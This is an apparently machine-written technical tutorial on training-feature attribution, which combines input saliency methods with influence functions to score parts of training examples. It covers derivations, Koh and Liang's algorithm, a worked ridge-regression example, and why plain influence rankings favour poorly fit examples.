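# Combining Input Saliency with Influence Functions to Trace Predictions to Parts of Training Examples

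## What input saliency and influence functions each explain

A trained model computes a prediction from its input and the parameters it learned in training, and an explanation can start from either. Input saliency (feature attribution) scores each part of the input, such as a word, token or pixel, by how much the model's output depends on it. Training data attribution (instance attribution) scores each training example by how much it affected the prediction. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, are a classic way to calculate the scores for training examples. Researchers have since combined the two methods to identify both the training examples that affected a prediction and the words or pixels in them that mattered.

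*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2021) gives an example of why someone would combine the two methods. A classifier for toxic tweets has learned to associate African American Vernacular English and certain punctuation marks with toxicity. Both associations are artifacts, meaning correlations between an input feature and the label that hold in the training data but not in the task itself. Suppose the classifier flags the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick". A saliency map of the tweet may hint at the problem by putting weight on "yo" or "!". A search for influential training examples may return "shut up!", but most readers would attribute its influence to the rudeness. The exclamation mark stands out only after someone scores each part of the training example by its effect on that example's influence on this test tweet, a step the paper calls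 training-feature attribution. The tweet is hypothetical, so the example isn't evidence for the idea.

### Saliency scores

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ importance scores. A saliency map, or heatmap, displays these scores. With one prediction and $d$ unknown scores, infinitely many sets of scores would fit, and there is no ground truth for choosing among them. The methods below differ in the properties their importance scores must satisfy. $F(x)$ denotes the model's score for the class of interest on input $x$.

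**Plain gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the class score near a given image by a linear function, and read the importance of each pixel off its weight:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient-based input saliency scores each pixel by the absolute value of the class score's gradient with respect to that pixel. For colour images, it uses the largest absolute value across the colour channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. A large score means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot.

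**Gradient times input.** The plain gradient ignores how much of a feature is present, and multiplying by the feature's value corrects this:

$$s_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. In a linear model, it is exactly each feature's contribution to the total. For text, the gradient is taken with respect to the embedding $e(t)$, the vector that represents token $t$ inside the model. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses $-\nabla_{e(t)} L_{\hat y} \cdot e(t)$, where $L_{\hat y}$ is the loss for the model's predicted label. It keeps the sign of this score, which is positive for tokens that support the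 prediction and negative for tokens that count against it.

Multiplying by the input always gives a feature with value zero a score of zero. If black is coded as 0, the saliency map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

**Integrated Gradients.** A gradient can be zero at the input even though the feature changed the output, because the function has flattened out by then. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, correct this by adding up gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, say, or an all-zero embedding) to the input:

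$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Their test case is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, since the slope is 1 for half of the path. This equals the full change in the output because Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that its scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline.

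**SmoothGrad.** Gradients of image networks also jump about between images that look identical to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the map over $m$ copies of the input with random Gaussian noise:

$$\hat s(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} s(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Judging by eye, they found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well on their images and that using more than 50 samples made little difference. A cleaner map is easier to read, but it may not be closer to what the network computes.

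All these formulas require only that $F$ be differentiable in the input, so $F$ does not have to be a class score. The combined methods use an influence score instead.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if a given training example had been left out. Retraining without the example would answer this, but doing so for every example in a large dataset takes far too much computation. The influence function instead uses a derivative to estimate the change without retraining.

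Let $z = (x, y)$ be a training example with its label, $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on it at parameters $\theta$, and $R(\theta)$ the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Training finds the $\hat\theta$ that minimises $R$. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the minimiser moves to

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z} = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At this new minimum the gradient of the reweighted objective is zero. Expanding that condition around the old $\hat\theta$, writing $\Delta$ for the parameter change and dropping the smallest terms, gives

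$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) + H\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The first term is zero, because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$. Solving for $\Delta$ and dividing by $\epsilon$ leaves the parameter change per unit of weight:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

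The gradient is the pull of the one example. The inverse Hessian corrects for the resistance of all the others: along a direction in which the training loss is nearly flat, the same pull moves the parameters further. The chain rule then carries the parameter change over to the loss on a test example:

$$\left.\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z})}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

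Leaving out $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so multiplying the derivative by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of removing it. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) gives the derivation for any measurement of the model's behaviour on a query, such as the test loss or a class score.

### Which way the sign points

Koh and Liang define the influence score as the derivative just given, so a positive score means that more weight on the training example raises the test loss, which makes the example harmful. They plot the negative of this score when they look for the most helpful images. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) puts a minus sign in front, so that positive means helpful. Han and colleagues also reverse the sign, then standardise the scores across the training set. The sign convention is still not settled, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) keeps Koh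 and Liang's. Anyone who confuses the two conventions will present the training examples that most support a prediction as evidence against it.

The convention from here on is the second one:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive score means that more weight on $z$ lowers the test loss, and that removing $z$ raises it by about $I/n$.

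The meaning of a score's sign depends on the label in the test loss as much as on the minus sign. With the true label, a positive score marks a training example that pushes the model towards the right answer. With the predicted label, which Han and colleagues use, it marks an example that supports the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. In a two-class problem, the gradients for the two labels point in opposite directions, so switching labels reverses the sign of every score for a misclassified input such as the "yo!" tweet. The predicted label is the natural choice for explaining a prediction.

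For example, suppose a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$ is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The minimiser is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient is $4 - 2 = 2$ for a test value of 2 and $4 - 10 = -6$ for the training value 10. Their product gives an influence score of $-12$, so the 10 is harmful, and removing it should lower the test loss by an estimated $12/4 = 3$. Actual retraining moves the mean to 2 and lowers the test loss from 2 to 0. The estimate correctly predicts a drop but overestimates its size, because removing one example in four is far from an infinitesimal change. In a training set of thousands, each example's share is tiny and the linear estimate is much more accurate.

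### Convexity, convergence and damping

Two steps of the derivation require assumptions. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ disappears only if training has reached the minimum. If the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point, $H$ can be inverted and "the model without this example" refers to a single model. Regularised logistic regression satisfies both conditions. Koh and Liang tested such a model, trained on handwritten digits, and found that the estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining.

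Neural networks satisfy neither condition, because their training losses have many minima and engineers usually stop training before the parameters reach one. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the Hessian is then singular or indefinite and the formula is undefined.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, to the Hessian before inverting it. Along a direction where the curvature is $h$, the inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient by $1/h$, and the damped inverse multiplies it by $1/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier barely changes for a direction of curvature 1. For a nearly flat direction of curvature 0.001, it falls from 1,000 to about 91, and for a perfectly flat direction, it goes from undefined to 100. A direction with negative curvature contributes with the wrong sign unless $\lambda$ is larger than the magnitude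 of that curvature.

To avoid that last problem, much later work also replaces $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J_i^\top H_{\hat y,i} J_i,$$

in which $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the model's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters and $H_{\hat y,i}$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ has no negative curvature so long as the loss is convex in the outputs, as cross-entropy is, so any positive $\lambda$ makes $G + \lambda I$ invertible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this form, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls damping the standard practical remedy for singular Hessians in deep networks.

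The corrected influence estimate may not be accurate, so it has to be tested empirically. Koh and Liang tested it on a convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 iterations. With $\lambda = 0.01$, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. However, the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

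Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2$ for moving away from the current parameters. The influence score therefore describes a model that starts from the trained parameters and stays close to them. They split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts. Three arise because influence functions estimate a different quantity from retraining: the start from trained parameters, the penalty, and the fact that training had not converged. Only the other two, the linear approximation and the inexact solution of the equations, are errors in the estimate, and in most of their networks these were at least ten times smaller. They call the quantity that the scores do track the proximal Bregman response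 function. It is the result of removing an example while keeping both the parameters and the predictions near their current values.

A single influence score from a neural network is not enough to support the claim that "without this example the model would have predicted otherwise". Claims about groups of examples are somewhat better supported. Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples with the highest positive influence scores and retrained BERT, a language model, as a classifier. On sentiment analysis, its confidence in the original predictions fell by 6.0% on average, compared with 1.7% after random removal. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, confidence fell by 11.6%, and random removal made almost no difference.

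### Two answers to one attribution question

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that feature attribution and data attribution address the same problem. For a model's output $f(x)$ on a test input $x$, feature attribution gives each input feature $x_i$ a score $\phi_i(x)$, data attribution gives each training example $x^{(j)}$ a score $\psi_j(x)$, and a third branch scores the model's internal components. The techniques are also similar. Covering part of an image with a grey square and observing the output corresponds to deleting a training example and retraining. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, while TracIn, a data attribution method, adds up products of gradients along the path the parameters took during training. This is a position paper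 and reports no experiment on combining the scores, but its notation shows that $\phi_i(x)$ does not identify training examples and $\psi_j(x)$ does not identify individual features.

The scores $\phi_i$ treat the parameters as fixed, so they can show that the "!" in a tweet raised the toxicity score, but not which training examples gave the "!" its weight. They also cover only the test input, so they cannot show a pattern in the training data that shaped the prediction but doesn't appear in the test text.

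Each score $\psi_j$ applies to a training example as a whole. In Koh and Liang's experiments with a network that distinguishes dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were photographs of dogs. The score shows that such a photograph helped, but doesn't show whether the animal, the background or the colours were the reason. A long document has even more parts that could be the reason. Better rankings, such as relative influence or the gradient cosine, change which examples rank highest but still don't show which parts of them mattered.

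Neither list has an entry for the exclamation mark in "shut up!". That entry needs two indices, one for the training example and one for the part within it. We can compute it by differentiating the influence score $I(z, z_{\text{test}})$ with respect to the training input.

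## The combined score and how to compute it

Besides the effect of removing a whole training example, Koh and Liang estimate how a prediction would change if the example stayed in the training set with a slightly different input, such as an image with one brighter pixel. This gives one number for each part of the training input, including the missing one for the exclamation mark in "shut up!".

### From removing an example to editing it

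Take a training example $z = (x, y)$ and an edited version $z_\delta = (x + \delta, y)$ with the same label. Now shift a little weight $\epsilon$ from the original to the edited version:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon} = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_\delta,\theta) - \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

The argument for a single reweighted example applies to each of the two added terms, so the parameter change is the difference between two influence calculations:

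$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon}}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big).$$

Replacing $z$ completely means shifting its full weight, $\epsilon = 1/n$. With the influence score $I$ as defined above, where positive means helpful, the test loss changes by about

$$-\frac1n\big(I(z_\delta, z_{\text{test}}) - I(z, z_{\text{test}})\big).$$

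An edit that raises the example's influence score therefore lowers the test loss.

If the input is continuous and the edit is small, a derivative can replace the difference between the two gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) \approx \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta.$$

The matrix in brackets has a row for each of the $p$ parameters and a column for each of the $d$ input features. Each column shows how the example's pull on the parameters changes as one feature changes. Substituting it into the influence score gives the combined score:

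$$\nabla_x I(z, z_{\text{test}})^\top = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the plain-gradient saliency formula with the influence score in place of the class score. Koh and Liang's version has a minus sign in front, so it points towards edits that raise the test loss. They also leave out the factor $1/n$ when defining the score but include it when explaining how to compute it. The factor changes the units of a heatmap but not its pattern.

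The formula treats $\hat\theta$ and $H$ as constants, although both depend on $x$. This causes no error if the loss is strictly convex and training has reached the minimum. The average gradient is then zero both before and after the edit, so the parameters must move just far enough to cancel the edit's effect on that average. For an infinitesimal edit, the formula gives this move exactly. The combined score, multiplied by $-1/n$, is therefore the exact slope of the retrained model's test loss as the training input changes. The estimate for removing an example is not guaranteed to be exact.

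### Replacing a word

A word can't become slightly different, but the formula with two influence scores still applies. Koh and Liang point out that it holds for an edit of any size, since only the shifted weight has to be small. They recommend it for text, although they had not tested attacks on discrete data themselves. To score word $k$ of a training example, replace it with a neutral word or a mask token and compute

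$$a_k = I(z, z_{\text{test}}) - I(z_{k \to \text{mask}}, z_{\text{test}}).$$

Suppose "shut up!" has an influence score of 5 on the "yo!" tweet and "shut up." has a score of 1.5. The exclamation mark then accounts for the difference of 3.5, and "shut up." accounts for the other 1.5.

The gradient approximates the same quantity. If $e(t)$ is the embedding of the original token and $e(r)$ that of its replacement, then

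$$a_k \approx \big(e(t) - e(r)\big)\cdot \nabla_{e(t)} I(z, z_{\text{test}}),$$

which becomes gradient times input when the replacement is the zero vector. The approximation assumes that the influence score changes along a straight line between the two embeddings. Embeddings of different words can be far apart, so this may be a poor assumption. Actual replacement avoids it but needs a new training gradient for every word, so a 200-word example takes 200 gradients, whereas the derivative covers all the words at once.

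### Attack and explanation in the 2017 paper

Koh and Liang focused mostly on attacks. They froze all but the top layer of their dog-and-fish network and looked for invisible edits to training images that would change its prediction on a chosen test image. At each of 100 steps, they moved every pixel slightly in the direction given by the derivative, then retrained. For 335 of the 591 correctly classified test images (57%), editing one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse the prediction. Editing two was enough for 77%, and editing ten was enough for all but one.

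The attack is good evidence that the derivative measures sensitivity, since the predictions changed in models that had actually been retrained. It also shows that a model can be highly sensitive to details nobody would offer as an explanation. The edited images looked the same as the originals, but the edits had moved them far in the network's last feature layer.

Koh and Liang end their derivation by noting that the score can help find the features of a training example "that are most responsible for the prediction", and they use it for this purpose later in the paper. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, credit them with the idea of pixel-by-pixel influence but go too far in writing that its potential for explanation "was not recognized".

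Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict whether a patient would return to hospital. The original data had 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not been readmitted, so three of the four remaining children were readmissions, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the model's weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 other features had larger weights than the child indicator. For one misclassified child, however, the four remaining training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The derivative over those four records showed that the child indicator contributed significantly to their influence. This is a complete training-feature attribution, though the model was linear and Koh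 and Liang had introduced the fault themselves.

### The algorithm

The formula cannot be computed directly for any large network. Forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. The matrix $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$ is also too big, with about 1.5 trillion entries for a network with 10 million parameters and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Koh and Liang avoid forming either matrix by computing only matrix-vector products.

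1. Compute the test gradient $v = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$, using the predicted label if the aim is to explain the prediction.
2. Solve $(H + \lambda I)\,s = v$ for the vector $s$, with damping $\lambda$ if the Hessian needs it.
3. For each training example, compute its gradient and take the dot product $s \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$. This is the influence score. Rank the examples and keep a few from the top and bottom.
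4. For each example kept, hold $s$ fixed and differentiate the same dot product with respect to the training input $x$.
5. Turn the result into one score per word or pixel with a saliency formula, and display the scores as a training heatmap.

The fourth step works because

$$s^\top \nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) = \nabla_x\big(s^\top \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big)^\top.$$

The expression in brackets on the right is a single number, so automatic differentiation can compute its gradient without building the matrix on the left. In a deep-learning library, this takes one backward pass to get the parameter gradient and a second backward pass through the first.

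The second step takes more care. Multiplying the Hessian of one example's loss by a vector takes about as long as computing that example's gradient, and the Hessian itself never has to exist in memory. One option is conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that uses the whole training set in every iteration. The other is a random estimate that starts from $u_0 = v$ and repeats

$$u_j = v + \big(I - \nabla^2_\theta L(z_{j},\hat\theta)\big)\,u_{j-1},$$

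where $z_j$ is a training example drawn at random. If the process settles, $u$ on average satisfies $Hu = v$, which is the equation to be solved. The loss must first be scaled down so that no curvature exceeds 1, or the estimate may grow without limit. Averaging $r$ runs of $t$ steps each makes it less noisy. On 55,000 handwritten digits, Koh and Liang got accurate scores from a logistic regression with 10 runs of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than there were training examples.

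With this estimate, ranking the entire training set for one test input takes on the order of $np + rtp$ operations. Computing one gradient per training example accounts for $np$, and the solve accounts for $rtp$. The heatmaps add only a second backward pass for each example kept, so scoring the parts of ten examples takes very little computation compared with finding those examples.

Finding them can be slow even for small models. Han and colleagues needed about 10 minutes per test sentence to score 10,000 training examples on one graphics card, with 8 of BERT's 12 layers frozen. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) reports that influence functions took about 13 minutes per test image for the final layer alone, on both handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Dot products of gradients over all layers, which don't use the Hessian, still took about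 9 minutes per digit.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues save time by using only the parameters of BERT's last layer. This shortens the gradients in the first three steps, but the fourth still requires differentiating through the whole network to reach the words. The heatmap then shows how an edit to the training text would matter if only the last layer were retrained. This is accurate for Koh and Liang's image network, whose other layers were frozen, but it's an approximation for a model whose other layers also learned from the example.

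Other influence scores need only small changes. For the gradient cosine, $s$ is the test gradient, so there is no equation to solve. But the cosine divides by the length of the training gradient, which also varies with $x$, so the division has to happen before the differentiation. Explaining a quantity other than the loss on one test example changes only the first step of the algorithm. *Concept Influence* (2026) gives the total loss on a set of test examples as one such quantity.

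### Four places for saliency

The training heatmap comes from differentiating the influence score with respect to the training input. Saliency can also enter through the test input, both inputs together, or the choice of what to measure on the test example.

| Where saliency enters | What to compute | Question it answers | Equations to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training input | $\nabla_x I$ | Which parts of this training example affect its influence on the prediction? | One per test input |
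| Test input | $\nabla_{x_{\text{test}}} I$ | Which parts of the test input make this training example matter? | One per training example shown |
| Both inputs | $\nabla_{x_{\text{test}}}\nabla_x I$ | Which part of the test input goes with which part of the training example? | One per test feature |
| Test gradient | $I$ for part of the output or input | Which training examples matter for this part? | One per part |

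**The test input.** Unlike an ordinary saliency map, a test heatmap of this kind differs for each training example. The word "yo" in the test input might explain why one training tweet is influential, and the exclamation mark why another is. Since $H$ is symmetric, we can swap the roles of the training and test examples in the algorithm above. We solve for $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, take its dot product with the test gradient, and differentiate with respect to $x_{\text{test}}$. The solution now depends on the training example, so ten test heatmaps for ten training examples require ten solves.

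Han and colleagues ran a version of this that deletes words instead of taking the derivative. They removed one word from a test sentence, recomputed all the influence scores, and checked how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed in the top ten. In sentiment analysis, 84% stayed after they removed a word of median saliency, compared with 65% after they removed the word that most supported the prediction. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 79% for a median word, 46% for the most supportive word, and 33% for the word that counted most against the prediction. Individual test words clearly affect which training examples rank highest, but a word's ordinary saliency score doesn't reliably predict how much.

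**Both inputs.** Two separate heatmaps don't show which parts belong together. Differentiating with respect to both inputs gives a table with a row for each test feature and a column for each training feature:

$$M = \big[\nabla_{x_{\text{test}}}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\big]^\top H^{-1}\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big].$$

The precedent comes from research on similarity models, which turn each of two inputs into a vector and take the dot product. The influence score has the same form, with loss gradients as the vectors and the inverse Hessian between them. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) describes "Hessian × Product", which multiplies each mixed second derivative by the values of the two features. These derivatives are taken with respect to the inputs, not the parameters as in the influence score's Hessian. The paper shows that this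 method is a special case of BiLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network by layer-specific rules. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) uses BiLRP to score pairs of words across two texts. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that BiLRP and integrated Jacobians both multiply two matrices, one for each input. The formula for $M$ does the same, with the inverse Hessian in the middle.

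The main difficulty is the size of the score table. A test sentence of 20 words and a training sentence of 30 make a readable table of 600 entries, but two images of 224 by 224 pixels make about 2.5 billion pairs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reduces the table by summing scores within patches and hiding entries close to zero. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels would still leave 38,416 pairs, far too many to show without hiding the entries near zero. Relevance propagation can also produce a heatmap for each image of a pair without displaying the full table.

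**The test gradient.** The remaining option keeps the influence score but narrows what it explains. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) studies models that label every word in a text, for example as part of the name of a person, place or organisation. A single influence score for the whole sentence would mix the reasons for all of these labels, so the paper's score uses only the loss on one stretch of the test output, such as the labels for "Manchester United", given the other labels in the sentence. It restricts the training loss in the same way, so it connects a stretch of training labels to a stretch of test labels. The score shows what would happen if the model had not seen those training labels, but not what would happen without the words themselves.

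On a linear model trained on 1,000 examples, the predicted effects of hiding labels correlated at 0.89 with the effects of retraining. Jain and colleagues also inserted an artificial token before people's names in some of the training texts, so that the model learned to label any word after the token as a person. For such a word in a test text, the most influential training word was next to the inserted token every time. Scores for whole examples ranked a text with the token first in only 26.3% of cases. A simple search for words with similar internal representations also found the planted problem, so the experiment supports working with parts of examples more than it supports influence functions. Scoring every possible stretch of every training text took too much computation, and for their large models they ignored the Hessian, used only the top layer's parameters and scored single words.

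The same narrowing is possible on the input side. In a text model with a separate table of input embeddings, each token has its own row of parameters, and the test gradient for that table is zero outside the rows of tokens in the test text. If we keep only the row for "yo" and take plain dot products without the Hessian, every training tweet that lacks "yo" scores zero. The resulting score is specific to one word, but this restriction assumes that the word's source must be other uses of the same word.

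### Sensitivity and contribution in a worked example

Bacha and George illustrate training-feature attribution with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, because its solution is simple enough for them to trace every prediction exactly. The true rule in their example is $y = x_1 + x_2$. Only one training point has a nonzero second feature, so the model can learn about that feature only from that point.

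The smallest version has two training points, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, both with label 2. The model minimises half the sum of squared errors plus half the sum of squared weights, which means the penalty is 1. Then

$$X^\top X + I = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 0\\ 0 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \tfrac15\begin{pmatrix}4\\4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

and the prediction for the test point $x_* = (0, 3)$ is $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$.

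Writing $A = (X^\top X + I)^{-1}$, the prediction splits exactly into a term for each feature $k$ of each training point $i$:

$$f(x_*) = \sum_i y_i \sum_k x_{ik}\,(A x_*)_k.$$

Here $A x_* = (0, 0.6)$. The second feature of the second point contributes $2 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 2.4$, and everything else contributes zero, as expected, since nothing else in the training data contains information about the second feature.

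For comparison, we compute the influence function for the prediction itself, so a positive score means the training point raises the prediction. The model's error on the second point is $1.6 - 2 = -0.4$, so the loss gradient is $-0.4 \times (0, 2) = (0, -0.8)$ and the influence score is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. The objective is a sum over examples, not an average, so the estimated drop in the prediction from removing the point is 0.48, with no factor of $1/n$. Removing the point actually reduces the second weight to zero and lowers the prediction by the full 2.4.

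The estimate is five times too small because the Hessian still includes the removed point. This point contributes 4 of the curvature of 5 along the second direction, and the penalty contributes the other 1. The point's leverage, its share of the curvature, is $4/5 = 0.8$, and dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives the correct value, $0.48/0.2 = 2.4$. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose this correction for models such as logistic regression, where it is approximate. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from five datasets of images, text and sound, and found that ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version was close to the results of retraining. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) finds that large removals need a further correction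 for the fraction of examples left. The ordinary estimate's error shrinks when other examples carry the same information. For example, with ten copies of the second point, each would have a leverage of about 0.1.

Leverage affects the size of the whole score. The more serious problem for a heatmap is how the score divides between the two features. With the model held fixed, the influence score of a training point $(a, b)$ with label 2 is

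$$S(a, b) = 0.6\,b\,(2 - 0.8a - 0.8b).$$

Its gradient at $(0, 2)$ is $(-0.96, -0.72)$. A heatmap would highlight the first feature more strongly, although that feature is zero and contributed nothing. It would also mark both features as lowering the prediction, although the entire prediction came from the second feature. Taking absolute values would remove the misleading signs but keep the wrong order.

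The calculation is correct. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) derives the exact change in ridge regression weights for any small change in the training inputs, and its formula gives the same $-0.96$ and $-0.72$ here. Retraining is also consistent with these values. Changing the second point to $(0.1, 2)$ lowers the prediction from 2.4 to 2.303, and changing it to $(0, 2.1)$ lowers it to 2.329.

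Both falls happen because the second weight shrinks. If the first feature rises above zero, the first weight can account for part of the label, which leaves less for the second weight. If the second feature grows while the label stays at 2, a smaller second weight is enough to fit the point. For a second training point $(0, b)$ with label 2, the retrained prediction is $6b/(1+b^2)$, which rises from 0 at $b = 0$ to 3 at $b = 1$ and then drops to 2.4 at $b = 2$. The gradient is the slope at $b = 2$, where the prediction is falling, and the contribution is the total change from $b = 0$ to $b = 2$, which is 2.4.

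| Method | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Exact decomposition of the prediction | 0 | 2.4 |
| Gradient of the influence score | −0.96 | −0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −1.44 |
| Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline | 0 | +0.48 |

Gradient times input removes the false highlight on the first feature but still has the wrong sign for the second. The table of feature pairs also has the wrong sign. After multiplication by both inputs, its only nonzero entry is $-1.44$, for the second test feature and the second training feature. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of $S$ along the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$. The slope falls steadily from 1.2 to $-0.72$, and its average of 0.24 times the distance of 2 gives $+0.48$. This result highlights the right feature with the right sign and equals the full influence score. Replacing the second feature with zero and taking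 the difference in influence gives the same result. Both results are too small because the influence function underestimates the effect, and dividing by one minus the leverage corrects them to 2.4.

The gradient measures sensitivity, so it is the right score for an attacker or a person testing robustness who wants to know which small edit to the training data would most change a prediction. Finding out what the model learned from a training example requires a contribution score, which compares the example with a version that lacks the feature. In the ridge example, setting the feature to zero is an obvious choice. A word or image patch could be replaced with a mask token, a blank or an average colour, among other options, and the scores can change with the choice.

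## Ranking the training examples

The calculations so far start from a training example already chosen from a ranking. Different influence scores can rank the same training set very differently, and a heatmap cannot correct a bad choice because it only shows which parts of the chosen example affect its score.

### Why plain influence returns odd examples

The last layer of a classifier shows where the trouble comes from. Let $f_i$ be the representation of training example $i$, meaning the vector that enters the last layer. Let $p_i$ be the model's class probabilities for that example, and $e_{y_i}$ the vector with a 1 for its label and 0 elsewhere. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the last layer's weights is $g_i = (p_i - e_{y_i})f_i^\top$, the model's error times the representation. The dot product of a test gradient and a training gradient therefore has two factors:

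$$g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_i = \big[(p_{\text{test}} - e_c)\cdot(p_i - e_{y_i})\big]\,\big[f_{\text{test}}\cdot f_i\big],$$

where $c$ is the predicted class. The second factor measures how similar the two inputs look to the model. The first depends on how badly the model fits each of them.

Suppose two training examples in a two-class problem share a label and are equally similar to the test input. The model gives that label a probability of 0.99 for one example and 0.05 for the other. Their errors are 0.01 and 0.95, so the second example scores 95 times as high as the first. The inverse Hessian rescales the directions of the gradient, but the score is still proportional to the error.

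An example that the model fits badly even after training is often mislabelled or unusual. Barshan and colleagues measured how such examples affect influence rankings, using a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used influence functions to select the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. Someone who traces several unrelated predictions will therefore keep seeing the same unusual photographs.

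This behaviour is useful for finding label errors. A mislabelled example looks unlike the others with its label, so the model has to memorise it, and the example has a large influence on its own prediction. This self-influence is $I(z, z) = g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i$. In *DualXDA*, Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024) test how well a method finds such examples by changing some training labels at random, retraining, and checking how early the changed examples appear in a ranking by self-influence.

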